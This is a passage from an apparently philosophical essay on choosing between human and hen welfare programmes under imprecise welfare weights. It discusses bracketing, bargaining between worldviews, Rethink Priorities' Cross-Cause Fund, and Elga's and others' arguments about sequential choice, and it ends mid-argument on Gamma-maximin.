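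Top-down and bottom-up bracketing give different answers in a case with three people and an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option A gives the first person 1 unit whatever happens, and gives 10 units to either the second or the third person, depending on the event. Option B gives the first person nothing, and gives 20 units to whichever of the other two would get nothing under A. B's total is 20 and A's is 11, whether or not the event happens. But nobody can say which option is better for the second person, or for the third, so bottom-up bracketing ignores them both and selects A, which is better for the first person. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it selects B.

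### A defence of the bottom-up version

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous forum essay, argues that A is the right choice. If all reasons to help come from individuals, the decision-maker should work out what each individual's prospects support before adding anything up. The first person then has a clear reason to object to B, while neither of the others has a clear reason to object to A, given what the decision-maker knows.

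The essay also answers a worry about arbitrariness. Anthony DiGiovanni, another co-author of the bracketing paper, had pointed out that people can divide an action's effects in many ways, and different divisions favour different actions. A donor might consider only the lives that nets save, or only the chance that nets make a very happy future less likely. Impartial Partially replies that effects can be divided by the individual they fall on, and that nobody chose this division to suit a conclusion. Top-down bracketing, by contrast, lets a group of one individual block a verdict as easily as a group that includes almost everyone, and it is unclear why it should.

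This is a good defence for someone who thinks about helping in terms of complaints. It is less convincing for the foundation, which decided at the outset to add up welfare. The second and third people are certain to receive 20 units between them under B and 10 under A. Someone who cares about totals has no reason to ignore that difference just because the recipient's name is unknown.

Clifton, in a comment on the essay, found the argument compelling but raised a problem about beings who will exist only if the decision-maker chooses one of the options. If not existing counts as zero welfare, every happy future person counts in favour of the option that leads to their existence. There may be vast numbers of such people on each side, so the total could be as unclear as before. Impartial Partially answers that a person who doesn't exist has no welfare level, not even zero, but that the suffering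 a person would experience is still a reason not to bring them into existence. The problem has practical importance for hens because farmers replace laying hens every year or two, so a campaign mostly helps birds that have not yet hatched and may change which ones do.

### Bracketing when the weights are imprecise

Kollin and colleagues assume full comparability, meaning that a unit of welfare for one beneficiary has a known value relative to a unit for any other. They leave imprecision about these relative values outside the scope of their paper. The foundation does not know these values, so it has to work out what bracketing implies when the welfare weights vary instead of the probabilities.

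Bottom-up bracketing sets no group aside here, because at every hen weight the human programme is better for people and the hen programme is better for hens. With both groups still included, the foundation is back to comparing 100 human units with anything from 20 to 500. Even a possible weight of zero would not remove a group. If the AI weight may be zero, the AI measure is still at least as good for AI systems at every possible weight and better at most of them, which counts as a clear answer.

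Top-down bracketing gives no verdict either. If we treat people as one beneficiary and hens as another, the effects on people clearly favor one option, the effects on hens clearly favor the other, and the combined effects don't clearly favor either. Kollin and colleagues give an example with this structure in which both versions of bracketing leave the options unranked.

Counting individuals makes the groups larger but doesn't change the result. Suppose the human programme gives 1 unit to each of 100 people, and the hen programme gives 0.25 hen units to each of 4,000 hens. For a group of all the people and 800 hens, the human programme ranks higher, since those hens' 200 units are worth at most 100 human units. Adding one more hen would make the ranking unclear. For a group of all the hens and 20 people, the hen programme ranks higher, since all 4,000 hens' 1,000 units are worth at least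 20 human units. Adding one more person would make that ranking unclear too. Because the two groups give opposite rankings, top-down bracketing doesn't rank the programmes.

Bracketing can't even exclude the joint programme. Switching to it from either of the other options helps one group and harms the other, so both comparisons are also unclear.

The foundation might still use bracketing for side effects. Suppose it is comparing two hen programmes that yield 1,000 and 600 hen units. The larger one also changes the number of insects living on farmland, which could be good or bad for them. If this effect might be large, maximality permits both programmes. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out the effect on insects and so selects the larger programme. In a choice between people and hens, leaving out the insects would still leave the foundation with its original problem.

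Another problem with bracketing is that it can rank three options in a circle. Different comparisons may set aside different beings, so A can rank above B and B above C, while C ranks above A. In response, Kollin and colleagues propose a choice rule that permits all three options in such a case, and a dynamic version of bracketing for series of choices.

### Picking, personal ties and splitting

The foundation may conclude that its evidence favours neither programme and pick one. Levi would allow this. He holds that a rational agent must choose an E-admissible option but, as far as expected value is concerned, may choose any of them.

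This differs from breaking a tie, because one extra unit of welfare would settle a choice between two exactly equal programmes. Here, the choice would remain open if the hen programme yielded anything between 200 and 5,000 hen units. A non-welfare consideration can therefore decide a choice that may affect hundreds of units of welfare. That is uncomfortable, but the foundation has already looked for a welfare-based reason to choose and found none.

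Tossing a coin is attractive because it gives both groups a chance. Impartial Partially discusses lotteries for choosing between saving one person and saving two others, on the view that numbers alone don't settle the choice. One could toss a fair coin or draw lots so that the pair has a two-thirds chance, and adjust the odds if some people have more at stake. The foundation couldn't adjust the odds for stakes without the hen weight it lacks. If it drew lots by headcount among 100 people and 4,000 hens, the hens would have about a 98% chance. Only the fair coin requires no view about how much each individual matters, but it also ignores how many individuals there are.

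A lottery can be impermissible even when every option it might select is permissible. Jansen and colleagues prove that a lottery is E-admissible only if all its possible results tie for best at a single point. The human and hen programmes tie for best at a weight of 0.1 when the joint programme is the only other option, so tossing a coin between them is then permissible. But suppose the foundation also has the fourth proposal from earlier, which yields 70 human units and 600 hen units. The coin toss yields an expected 50 human units and 500 hen units, which is worse than the fourth proposal at every weight. The foundation may still fund either programme, but it has a clear reason not to toss a coin between them.

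Donors could instead choose by personal ties. A founder who lost a relative to malaria might fund the human programme, and one who grew up near a battery farm might fund the hens. For a single donor this seems harmless, since either choice is permissible on welfare grounds. But if many donors did the same, hens would get very little, because most people's ties are to other people. This would happen even though no donor had judged that hens matter less. A donor who minds this has a reason to toss a coin or give to the hens, but that reason depends on what other donors do.

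Splitting the money evenly has a separate justification if benefits are proportional to funding, because it guarantees at least 60% of the greatest possible benefit (60 units out of 100, or 300 out of 500), more than any other split. Either programme alone could achieve as little as 20%. These percentages are the same in human and hen units. On Levi's scale for judging compromises, the even split scores exactly 0.5 at both ends of the range, the lowest score he accepts.

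The even division is best by this standard only because the crossover weight is the same number of times larger than the bottom of the range as it is smaller than the top. With a lower bound of 0.05 instead of 0.02, the best guarantee would come from giving about 38% to the human programme. (Dividing the money according to how much confidence each weight deserves is another approach, but it needs confidence levels that the foundation doesn't have.)

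The case for splitting also depends on wanting to do fairly well on every view. Someone who only wants to do the most good has no reason to prefer the split, because it ties with funding either programme alone at a hen weight of 0.1 and does less good than one of them at every other weight. They can pick either programme without further justification, but shouldn't tell donors that the evidence favoured it.

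## Using probabilities or budget shares in place of a range

A foundation that doesn't want to pick a programme arbitrarily could replace its range of hen weights with probabilities. It could then calculate an expected hen weight and fund whichever programme has the higher expected total. It could also put probabilities on worldviews, each with its own exact weights, and divide the budget among them. Both methods produce a definite allocation.

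### The averaging problem

Spreading probability evenly over the range has the same problem the foundation had with midpoints, because the mean of an even spread is the midpoint. The foundation would favour the hen programme if it counted in human units and spread probability evenly over hen weights, but the human programme if it counted in hen units and spread probability evenly over human weights.

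The two calculations use different units and different probabilities, since weights spread evenly on one scale are bunched together on the other. The foundation can find out which difference matters by holding the probabilities fixed and changing only the unit.

| Probabilities | Human v hen programme, in human units | Human v hen programme, in hen units |
|---|---|---|
| Even over hen weights, 0.02 to 0.5 | 100 v 260 | 671 v 1,000 |
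| Even over human weights, 2 to 50 | 100 v 67 | 2,600 v 1,000 |
| Even on a logarithmic scale | 100 v 149 | 1,491 v 1,000 |
| Half on a hen weight of 0.02, half on 0.5 | 100 v 260 | 2,600 v 1,000 |

With either of the even spreads, the same programme wins in both units, so the original disagreement came entirely from what "evenly" means. With the logarithmic spread or the two separate weights, changing only the unit reverses the result. Choosing a distribution therefore doesn't always stop the result from depending on the unit, as it did under the worst-case and regret rules.

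The reversal is possible because the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. If $w$ is the hen weight, one human unit is worth $1/w$ hen units, and whenever $w$ is uncertain

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{w}\right] > \frac{1}{E[w]}.$$

If hen weights of 0.02 and 0.5 are equally likely, the left side is 26 and the right side is about 3.8. Counting in human units therefore favours hens, and counting in hen units favours people. The human programme wins in human units only if the probability that the hen weight is 0.02 is above 83%, but in hen units it wins if that probability is above 17%.

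This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, so its expected contents seem to be 1.25 times yours, and you should swap. But the same reasoning would then imply that you should swap back.

The argument for swapping is mistaken because it treats the contents of your envelope as a fixed unit, although that unit is larger in exactly the cases where swapping loses money. Counting in pounds avoids the mistake. If the envelopes contain £100 and £200, swapping gains £100 if you hold the smaller sum and loses £100 if you hold the larger, so on average it makes no difference. The foundation has no equivalent of the pound unless it can say which being's welfare has the same value whichever theory is true.

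### Fixing the value of human welfare

The most common answer is to fix human welfare, because people know it from their own case. Learning that a headache involves fewer neurons than scientists had thought would not make headaches matter less. On this view, a theory about hens describes how much of something familiar a hen has. Uncertainty about the hen weight is then factual, like uncertainty about how much gold is in a mine, and the expected total in human units is the correct one. Hen units would also fail if hens might not matter at all, because the expected human weight would be infinite.

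If this is right, the foundation should fund the hen programme when it gives equal probability to the two weights. But theories that disagree about hens may also disagree about people, as the earlier comparison between pleasure-only and broader theories showed. Suppose theory A puts the hen weight at 0.02 and theory B puts it at 0.5, and a unit of human welfare is worth $r$ times as much if A is true as it is if B is true. With equal probabilities, the human programme has the higher expected value when

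$$100r + 100 > 20r + 500, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad r > 5.$$

If we give human welfare the same value on both theories, $r$ is 1. If we instead give hen welfare the same value on both, $r$ is 25, because a unit of human welfare is worth 50 units of hen welfare on theory A and 2 on theory B. The foundation's choice therefore depends on whether human welfare is more than five times as valuable on theory A as on theory B.

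A defender of human units would say that $r$ must be 1, since a headache feels the same to the person who has it whichever theory is true. A critic can reply that feeling a headache doesn't reveal its size on any absolute scale. A robot that feels nothing could learn by interviewing people that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but not how bad either one is. If it then felt a stubbed toe, it still couldn't tell whether theory A or theory B gave that feeling more value.

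The critic's reply is strongest when the theories also differ about people, for example about whether a brain with more neurons contains more welfare in total. The foundation could try to estimate $r$ for each pair of theories, but it would probably get a range for $r$ as well.

Relying on one's own experience also gives odd results when two species do it. Suppose humans and an intelligent alien species agree that an alien unit is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as a human one. Humans then value an alien unit at 1.25 human units, and the aliens value a human unit at 1.25 alien ones. If each species can produce either 1.1 units for itself or 1 unit for the other, each will help the other. Both then get 1 unit instead of 1.1, which is worse whatever the true ratio is.

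One answer is that the two sides have different evidence, because neither has felt what the other feels, and that they could agree that each will help its own kind. Hens have no such point of view, so the example gives the foundation no reason to count in hen units, but it does show that human units are not an impartial standard.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund works

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses exact probabilities and weights to compare helping people with helping animals. It pools donations and passes them to other funds that work on global health, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An online tool called the Donor Compass lets people run a version of the fund's model with their own assumptions.

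According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, researchers first simulate each recipient fund's effects thousands to millions of times. This gives a distribution of the fund's cost-effectiveness in units specific to that fund, such as years of chicken suffering averted.

The team then defines several worldviews and gives each one a credence. For every kind of animal, a worldview includes a probability of moral status and a conditional weight, which is how much a year of the animal's suffering counts if the animal matters. Suppose one hen has a 50% chance of feeling pain and a conditional weight of 1, while another certainly feels pain and has a conditional weight of 0.5. Both have an expected weight of 0.5, but helping the first hen might do no good, so it can score lower under a risk-averse worldview.

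Each worldview also has a cluelessness factor between 0 and 1 for each of six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. A factor of 1 counts all effects in that period in full, while a factor of 0 leaves them out on the grounds that any guess about whether they are good or bad would be arbitrary. These factors are a numerical answer to Mogensen's problem, but they are cruder than bracketing because they discount periods of time instead of particular beneficiaries. At launch, 5 of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, ignored all effects more than 100 years away.

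Other inputs account for effects that fade, distrust of extreme simulation results, and the ways advanced AI might change a fund's usefulness. The model uses all of these inputs to turn each fund's distribution into a single score under each worldview.

Six aggregation methods then combine the scores. Each allocates the whole budget, and the final allocation is the average of the six results, weighted by the team's confidence in each method. The model allocates money in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that received money to reflect diminishing returns, so a different fund may be best next.

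The unit of account is human, but it has changed since launch, when a year of human life had a weight of 1. The later methodology instead gives that weight to a year lived with disability. This doesn't affect how any single worldview ranks the funds, but it could matter when a method averages scores across worldviews. If one worldview counts a year of disability as 0.8 of a year of life and another counts it as 2, changing the unit reduces the second's influence on the average by a factor of 2.5 relative to the first's. Using a human unit therefore doesn't fully solve the averaging problem, because there are several human units to choose from.

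### Shares and averages

The choice of aggregation method can change the allocation completely. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example, based on data from March 2026, of a donor with $10 million. The donor is 80% confident in a worldview that distrusts the most optimistic simulations and 20% confident in one that takes expected values at face value and counts far-future generations. The best recipient is GiveWell under the first worldview and Sentinel Bio, a fund that works to prevent biological catastrophes, under the second.

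Under credence-weighted aggregation, each worldview's share of the budget goes to the fund that scores highest under it, so GiveWell receives $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means averaging each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and giving the whole budget to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio then gets all $10 million, because its score under the 20% worldview is about 10³¹, reflecting how many future lives preventing extinction could save, while GiveWell scores about 20,000 under both worldviews.

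On the published scores, GiveWell would beat Sentinel Bio if credence in the non-sceptical worldview fell below about 4%. The threshold is that high only because the sceptical worldview gives Sentinel Bio a negative score. If that score were zero, a credence of 2 in 10²⁷ would be enough to send Sentinel Bio the whole budget.

These two worldviews differ about risk, but the same methods apply to welfare weights. Suppose the foundation is 80% confident in a hen weight of 0.02 and 20% confident in a weight of 0.5, and that benefits are proportional to funding. In human units, the hen programme has the higher expected total, at 116 to the human programme's 100. In hen units, the human programme has the higher total, at 4,040 to 1,000. Credence-weighted shares give the human programme 80% of the money in either unit, because they depend only on which programme is best under each worldview. With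 these shares, a shift of one percentage point in credence moves 1% of the budget, whereas a small shift can move the whole budget when the foundation maximises an expected total.

However, budget shares ignore the size of the possible gains and losses. If the hen programme yielded 4,900 hen units instead of 1,000, it would be worth 98 human units at a weight of 0.02 and 2,450 at 0.5. The human programme would still get 80% of the money. Moving that 80% to the hen programme would lose less than 2 human units at the lower weight and gain 1,880 at the higher one.

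Another example from Rethink Priorities has the same feature. The budget is $100 million, and 40% of the credence goes to animal-friendly worldviews, which give chickens a weight of 0.4, fish 0.3, shrimp 0.1 and other invertebrates 0.05. Animal welfare funds receive exactly $40 million. Doubling all four weights would not change that amount, because animal funds already rank first under those worldviews.

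Shares also depend on how worldviews are divided. Suppose the foundation treats its 80% and 20% credences as a single worldview that is unsure about hens. In human units, the entire budget then goes to the hen programme. If the foundation treats the two weights as separate worldviews, 80% goes to the human programme. The Cross-Cause Fund puts doubt about moral status inside each worldview and represents disagreement about conditional weights with several worldviews. There may be good reasons for this, but whether a doubt is placed within a worldview or between worldviews can change where a large part of the budget goes.

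### Bargaining between worldviews

No existing account of moral uncertainty supports dividing money in proportion to one's credences, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They also give an example about animals in which this method fails badly. It is still intuitively attractive, and philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars.

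Water is about to flood two mine shafts, one holding 10 giraffes and the other 20 canaries. Fully blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it, but the others drown. Partly blocking both kills every animal. Leaving both open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The rescuer is equally torn between Singer's view, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and Kagan's, on which, in this example, it counts a quarter as much.

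Singer's view favours blocking the canaries' shaft and Kagan's favours blocking the giraffes'. If the rescuer gives half the effort to each, all the animals die. Leaving both shafts open achieves 90% of the best possible result on either view: the equivalent of 18 giraffes out of 20 on Singer's, and 9 out of 10 on Kagan's. (The paper's table has 16 and 8, which don't match its numbers of survivors, but the point is the same.)

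The foundation would have a similar problem if it received the fourth proposal. With equal credence in hen weights of 0.02 and 0.5, using budget shares would split the money evenly between the human and hen programmes. The fourth proposal would get nothing because it isn't the best option at either weight, even though it beats the even split at every hen weight.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose treating the decision as a negotiation in which imagined representatives of each theory can agree to a compromise. In one example, a donor is torn between a view that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Equal gifts to a fertility charity and a contraception charity would cancel out. Both representatives would prefer to fund malaria nets, so under this approach the donor should fund those instead.

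The Nash bargain, named after the mathematician John Nash, is one way to calculate a compromise. It chooses the option with the highest product of the theories' gains over what they would get without a deal, after raising each gain to the power of the theory's credence. If the alternative to a deal is that nobody gets anything, and a share $h$ goes to the human programme, the foundation with 80% and 20% credences would maximise

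$$(20 + 80h)^{0.8}\,(500 - 400h)^{0.2}.$$

The best value of $h$ is 0.95. Changing the unit multiplies each bracket by a constant and leaves the answer the same.

| Method, with 80% credence in a hen weight of 0.02 and 20% in 0.5 | Human share, counting in human units | Human share, counting in hen units |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected total | 0% | 100% |
| Credence-weighted shares | 80% | 80% |
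| Nash bargain, with nothing if there is no deal | 95% | 95% |

Bargaining therefore avoids the unit problem and can find compromises that budget shares miss. Its weakness is that the result depends on an assumption about what happens without a deal, and no facts about hens or people determine which assumption is right. For example, if each representative could spend their own share of the money without a deal, no other division between the two programmes would be better for both, so the bargain would leave the human share at 80%.

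The Cross-Cause Fund uses several methods partly because of disagreements like these. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that it gives priority to bargaining methods, to keep one extreme view from taking over the budget. Averaging limits the damage from any one method but doesn't remove it. If a donor in the $10 million example split their confidence equally between credence-weighted shares and expected choiceworthiness, averaging would give GiveWell $4 million and Sentinel Bio $6 million.

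### What the fund has allocated

Animal welfare receives a large part of the fund's recommended allocation of an assumed $200 million budget. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement put the share at 46% in May 2026. The FAQ says this is because there are so many animals, helping each one costs little, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. It adds that animal funds don't get everything because future people also count, animals may matter far less than humans, and global health funds can absorb more money before their returns fall.

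The first distribution was much smaller than the assumed budget. Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that it came to more than $700,000 and followed the recommended split.

The model has welfare weights for humans and animals but not for AI systems, and the AI fund on its list works on making AI safe for people. Rethink Priorities says it may consider digital minds and AI welfare in the longer term. Leaving AI systems out has the same effect on the allocation as giving them a weight of zero, although the organisation doesn't claim that their weight is zero. To include them, it would have to assign exact credences and conditional weights, for which there is even less evidence than for hens.

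Rethink Priorities has also promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which would show how much the allocation depends on each input. Staff said in May that it would come soon, but according to the later methodology it was still in progress. The organisation does say that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can substantially shift how money is divided within animal welfare, because invertebrates are so numerous.

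The discussion of the launch included one partial test. The model reduced the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI safety work by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would make other efforts pointless. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities called this an approximation based on informal conversations and his own judgement, but said that raising it to 90% would not substantially change what animal welfare receives. We learn little about the welfare weights from this, because the reduction applies equally to help for people and help for animals.

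### Exact inputs or a range

The main objection to exact credences is that they hide arbitrary choices behind a precise result. A foundation that can't justify choosing one hen weight between 0.02 and 0.5 rather than another will struggle to justify having 80% confidence in one of them rather than 70%. Nick Laing, commenting on the launch, argued that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions could reflect the interests of the people who made them, and that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Davis disputed his account of the team, and said that no organisation in the field is free of bias and that publishing the inputs lets critics identify specific mistakes.

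When a donor uses explicit estimates instead of intuition, other people can examine the errors and guesses in them. This has already happened at least once. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter, asked how the model produced its range of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar by cage-free campaigns. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities checked the figure, found a typing error and changed the upper limit to 29. She also explained that one of the two underlying estimates included a 70% reduction, which she called a rough guess.

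Grilo's complaint about the Donor Compass is harder to answer. The lowest preset in its short quiz gives animals zero weight, and the next lowest gives shrimp 0.1% of the weight of humans. Grilo pointed out that someone who thinks welfare is proportional to the number of neurons would give shrimp about a millionth, so they have to choose between zero and a figure 1,000 times too high. Davis agreed that more low options could be valuable. He said that the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers, and that people with detailed opinions should use the advanced mode, where they can enter their own weights.

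The advanced mode solves the problem for people who know what to enter. Grilo answered that the default options should still cover the range of reasonable disagreement, and he seems right, because people who are unsure about animals are the most likely to rely on the defaults. A few preset points can leave out part of a range without anyone noticing, but someone who writes down the lowest and highest weights they accept has to decide whether to include a millionth.

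The best argument for the fund's approach is that the fund has to allocate every dollar. Rethink Priorities concedes that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible and that a range would be more candid, but says that "a range can't tell anyone how to split a donation". That is true of the foundation's range of hen weights, which permits every split between people and hens if returns are constant. Someone who then picks a split is also choosing arbitrarily, and may find that choice harder to explain than a model whose inputs anyone can change.

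A funder can choose one allocation and still publish a range. Suppose the foundation uses credence-weighted shares and puts between 50% and 80% of its credence on a hen weight of 0.02, with the rest on 0.5. The human programme's share is then between 50% and 80%. The foundation could give it 65%, say that any share in that interval would have been equally defensible, and pay for further research only if the difference mattered. It would still have to justify using budget shares instead of maximising the expected total, which, with the same credences, would give everything to the hens if welfare were measured in human units and everything to people if it were measured in hen units.

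## Making a series of decisions

A foundation that picks a permissible programme this year will face a similar choice next year, and perhaps others sooner. Even if each choice is permissible, together they can lead to a result that is worse, at every welfare weight for hens, than another result the foundation could have achieved.

### Permissible steps to a worse result

Suppose the foundation has set its budget aside for a human programme that yields 110 human units, but can then move the money to the hen programme, which yields 1,000 hen units. The move is an improvement if the hen weight is above 0.11 and a loss if it is below, so it is permissible. Later the foundation can move the money again, to a human programme that yields 100 human units. This is also permissible, because 100 human units are worth more than 1,000 hen units if the hen weight is below 0.1. But the foundation has now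 exchanged 110 human units for 100. If all three programmes had been available at once, maximality would have ruled out the final one.

Refusing offers can have a similar result. Suppose the foundation can accept a "hen offer", giving up 100 human units for 1,100 hen units, and a "human offer", giving up 1,000 hen units for 110 human units. The hen offer is an improvement if the hen weight is above about 0.091, and the human offer is an improvement if the weight is below 0.11. The foundation may refuse either offer, but accepting both would bring a net gain of 10 human units and 100 hen units.

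| Response | Change in total at hen weight 0.02 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the hen offer | −78 | 10 | 450 |
| Accept only the human offer | 90 | 10 | −390 |
| Accept both | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone with an exact hen weight would never refuse both, because every weight is either above 0.091 or below 0.11.

### Elga's argument for exact numbers

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses two bets with the same structure. Bet A loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both gains $5 whether or not the claim is true. The person offered the bets knows that both are coming, cares only about money, and doesn't change their opinion of the claim in between. Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both, though he admits he has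 no further argument for this.

If the person's probability for the claim runs from 10% to 80%, maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing each bet when it is offered. A stricter rule might require people to bet as if their probability were the midpoint, 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to fix a probability, it would be odd if the same evidence fixed the value of a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

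The argument also applies to welfare weights. It holds even if nobody ever finds out how much a hen's welfare was worth, because 10 human units and 100 hen units are a gain at any hen weight. The foundation would have to act on a single hen weight, though not on any particular one. Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several exact probabilities, so one foundation could use a weight of 0.09 and another 0.3. Either weight would prevent both mistakes, but choosing it would be as arbitrary as before.

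People still use the argument to reject imprecision. In a 2026 forum post, Vasco Grilo shares *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and agrees with it. He is therefore unconcerned by an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to another.

### Judging whole plans

The foundation could apply its rule to plans instead of single offers. Its four plans are the four responses in the table. Accepting both offers is better than refusing both at every hen weight, so maximality excludes refusing both even without an exact weight. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

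Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga's calculation treats each bet as if the other didn't exist. What the first bet is worth depends on what the person will do about the second. Gamma-maximin shows the difference this makes. Taken alone, the hen offer could lose 78 human units and the human offer 390, so the rule refuses each. But if the foundation had already accepted the hen offer, it would accept the human offer as well, because that raises its lowest total from −78 to 12. If it had refused the hen offer, it would refuse the human offer too. It can foresee all this, so when the hen offer arrives it is really choosing between both offers and neither, and it accepts. (The answer is the same in hen units.)

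This reply requires people to predict their own later choices. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that people with imprecise probabilities usually can't. She compares them to someone who glimpses a jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150, and whose answer will be a whim that could easily have been different. A foundation that follows maximality has the same difficulty, since the rule doesn't determine its response to the second offer. It has to decide on both answers at the start and then keep to them.

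Elga objects to requiring people to keep plans for their own sake, which he thinks is no better than a rule against breaking mirrors. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused bet A and now faces bet B, and in another she faces only bet B. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both, so he sees no reason why she should be free to refuse bet B in one and not in the other.

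That is a serious objection for Sally. A foundation is in a different position if charities hire staff because of its plans. This gives it a reason to keep its plans, but the reason applies only to plans that others rely on.

Planning also has practical limits. In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams argues that a theory of choice is of little use to real people if it requires them to adopt a complete plan for every situation that might arise. The foundation can list the grants it expects to consider this year, but not those of the next decade.

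### Letting past choices count

Levi denies that cases like Elga's pose a problem. According to Elga, Levi thinks people don't have to use the same probabilities in two separate decisions, and that requiring this would make their judgements too rigid over time. This reply doesn't rely on memory or commitment. It is reasonable for unrelated grants made years apart, but much less reasonable when the foundation knows from the start about both offers and what it will lose by refusing both.

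Williams proposes an intermediate rule for choices that depend on an indeterminate fact, such as whether someone will survive a process as the same person. The decision-maker keeps a "score" of the views not yet ruled out. Each choice removes the views on which it would have been wrong, and each later choice must be best on at least one remaining view.

If the foundation refuses the hen offer, it rules out every hen weight above 0.091. The human offer is an improvement at every remaining weight, so the foundation must accept it. In the earlier example, moving from 110 human units to the hens rules out every weight below 0.11. A further move to 100 human units would require a weight of 0.1 or less, so the score does not allow it.

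Elga had considered a similar proposal, in which people's opinions narrow to fit what they do, and rejected it because putting on a rain poncho shouldn't make anyone more confident of rain. Williams avoids this problem by keeping the score separate from beliefs, so the foundation would still think the hen weight could be anything from 0.02 to 0.5. *Decision making under indeterminacy* also describes an alternative in which people do make up their minds when forced to act, though arbitrarily.

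Following the score requires memory but little foresight. One can still ask, as with Sally, why the past should matter at all. But ignoring the score can lead to a guaranteed loss, and following it never requires an impermissible choice, because an option that is best at one of the remaining weights is best at a weight in the full range.

A puzzle that Elga raised for Williams shows that memory isn't always enough. Suppose the foundation accepts only two theories, with hen weights of 0.02 and 0.5. It can fund the human or the hen programme now, or wait a month, receive 1 extra human unit, and then choose. It expects to make the later choice by tossing a coin. Waiting is then worth 61 units on the low theory, where funding the human programme now is worth 100, and 301 on the high theory, where funding the hen programme now is worth 500. E-admissibility therefore excludes waiting, even though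 either programme would be worth 1 unit more after the wait. Williams thinks waiting is the right choice. One of his remedies is to decide now what to fund in a month, so even this approach needs some planning.

### Wise choice and dynamic bracketing

Kollin and colleagues adopt a method called wise choice, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz developed. The decision-maker first discards any plan that, at some point, is worse than another plan still open at that point. They then choose a plan whose result is no worse than that of any other remaining plan.

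In the example of the three programmes, the foundation can keep the 110 human units, move to the hens and stay there, or move to the hens and then to 100 human units. Wise choice permits the first two plans. It rules out the third because the foundation could have kept the 110 units at the start, which is better than ending with 100 at every hen weight.

The foundation has to anticipate the later choice and remember what it gave up. Once it has switched to the hens, 100 human units are not clearly worse than 1,000 hen units, so it can rule them out only by remembering the 110 it gave up. Kollin and colleagues accept that this violates the principle that people should look only forward. They consider the violation minor because wise choice never requires anyone to take an option that is worse than another one available at the time. They are more sceptical of "resolute" choice, which treats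 a series of decisions as a single choice made at the start and can require people to take such an option.

People who use bracketing need a method for making a series of decisions because bracketing can rank options in a circle. This can happen with two beneficiaries and an event whose probability is completely unknown.

| Option | First beneficiary | Second beneficiary, if the event happens | Second beneficiary, if it doesn't |
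|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

C has a higher total than A either way. But it is unclear how B compares with A or with C for the second beneficiary. Bracketing therefore counts only the first beneficiary in those two comparisons, and ranks A above B and B above C.

Suppose a donor who has A can swap it for a slightly worse version of A. If they refuse, they can swap A for B, and if they refuse that, for C. Reasoning backwards, the donor would take C over A at the last step, so they would take B at the step before to avoid ending up with C. Bracketing ranks even the worse version of A above B, so they take the worse version at the start, even though they could have kept A by refusing every swap.

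Dynamic bracketing prevents this by applying wise choice first, with every beneficiary included. That removes the plans that end in either version of A, since C has a higher total. Bracketing then compares the plans that end in B and C, and picks B. The donor has to refuse the worse version of A to get B, although bracketing ranks B below that version in a direct comparison. Kollin and colleagues defend this by arguing that a clear verdict about everyone should take precedence. They are less sure how the method handles research, since it may not always recommend gathering information that would make an unclear effect clear, even when that seems obviously right.

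For the choice between people and hens, dynamic bracketing adds nothing to wise choice, because bracketing couldn't rank those programmes in the first place.

### Gamma-maximin and free information

Schervish and colleagues prove that people who follow Gamma-maximin, maximality or E-admissibility can't be exploited through a finite set of bets that they would clearly accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. But Gamma-maximin violates the independence principle, and they note that this makes it incoherent in some series of decisions. Troffaes mentions that Seidenfeld has argued against the rule on such grounds. This incoherence can lead people to refuse free information.

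Suppose a new human programme has a 50% chance of yielding 120 human units and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected yield is 60. An established programme yields 50 for certain. A decision-maker using gamma-maximin picks the new one.

Someone then offers the foundation a free pilot study. The study gives the right answer with probability $r$, whether or not the new programme works, but $r$ is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The chance that the programme works is $r$ after a positive result and $1-r$ after a negative one. Either way the chance could be as low as 10%, so the new programme's lowest expected yield falls to 12, and under Gamma-maximin the foundation switches to the established programme.

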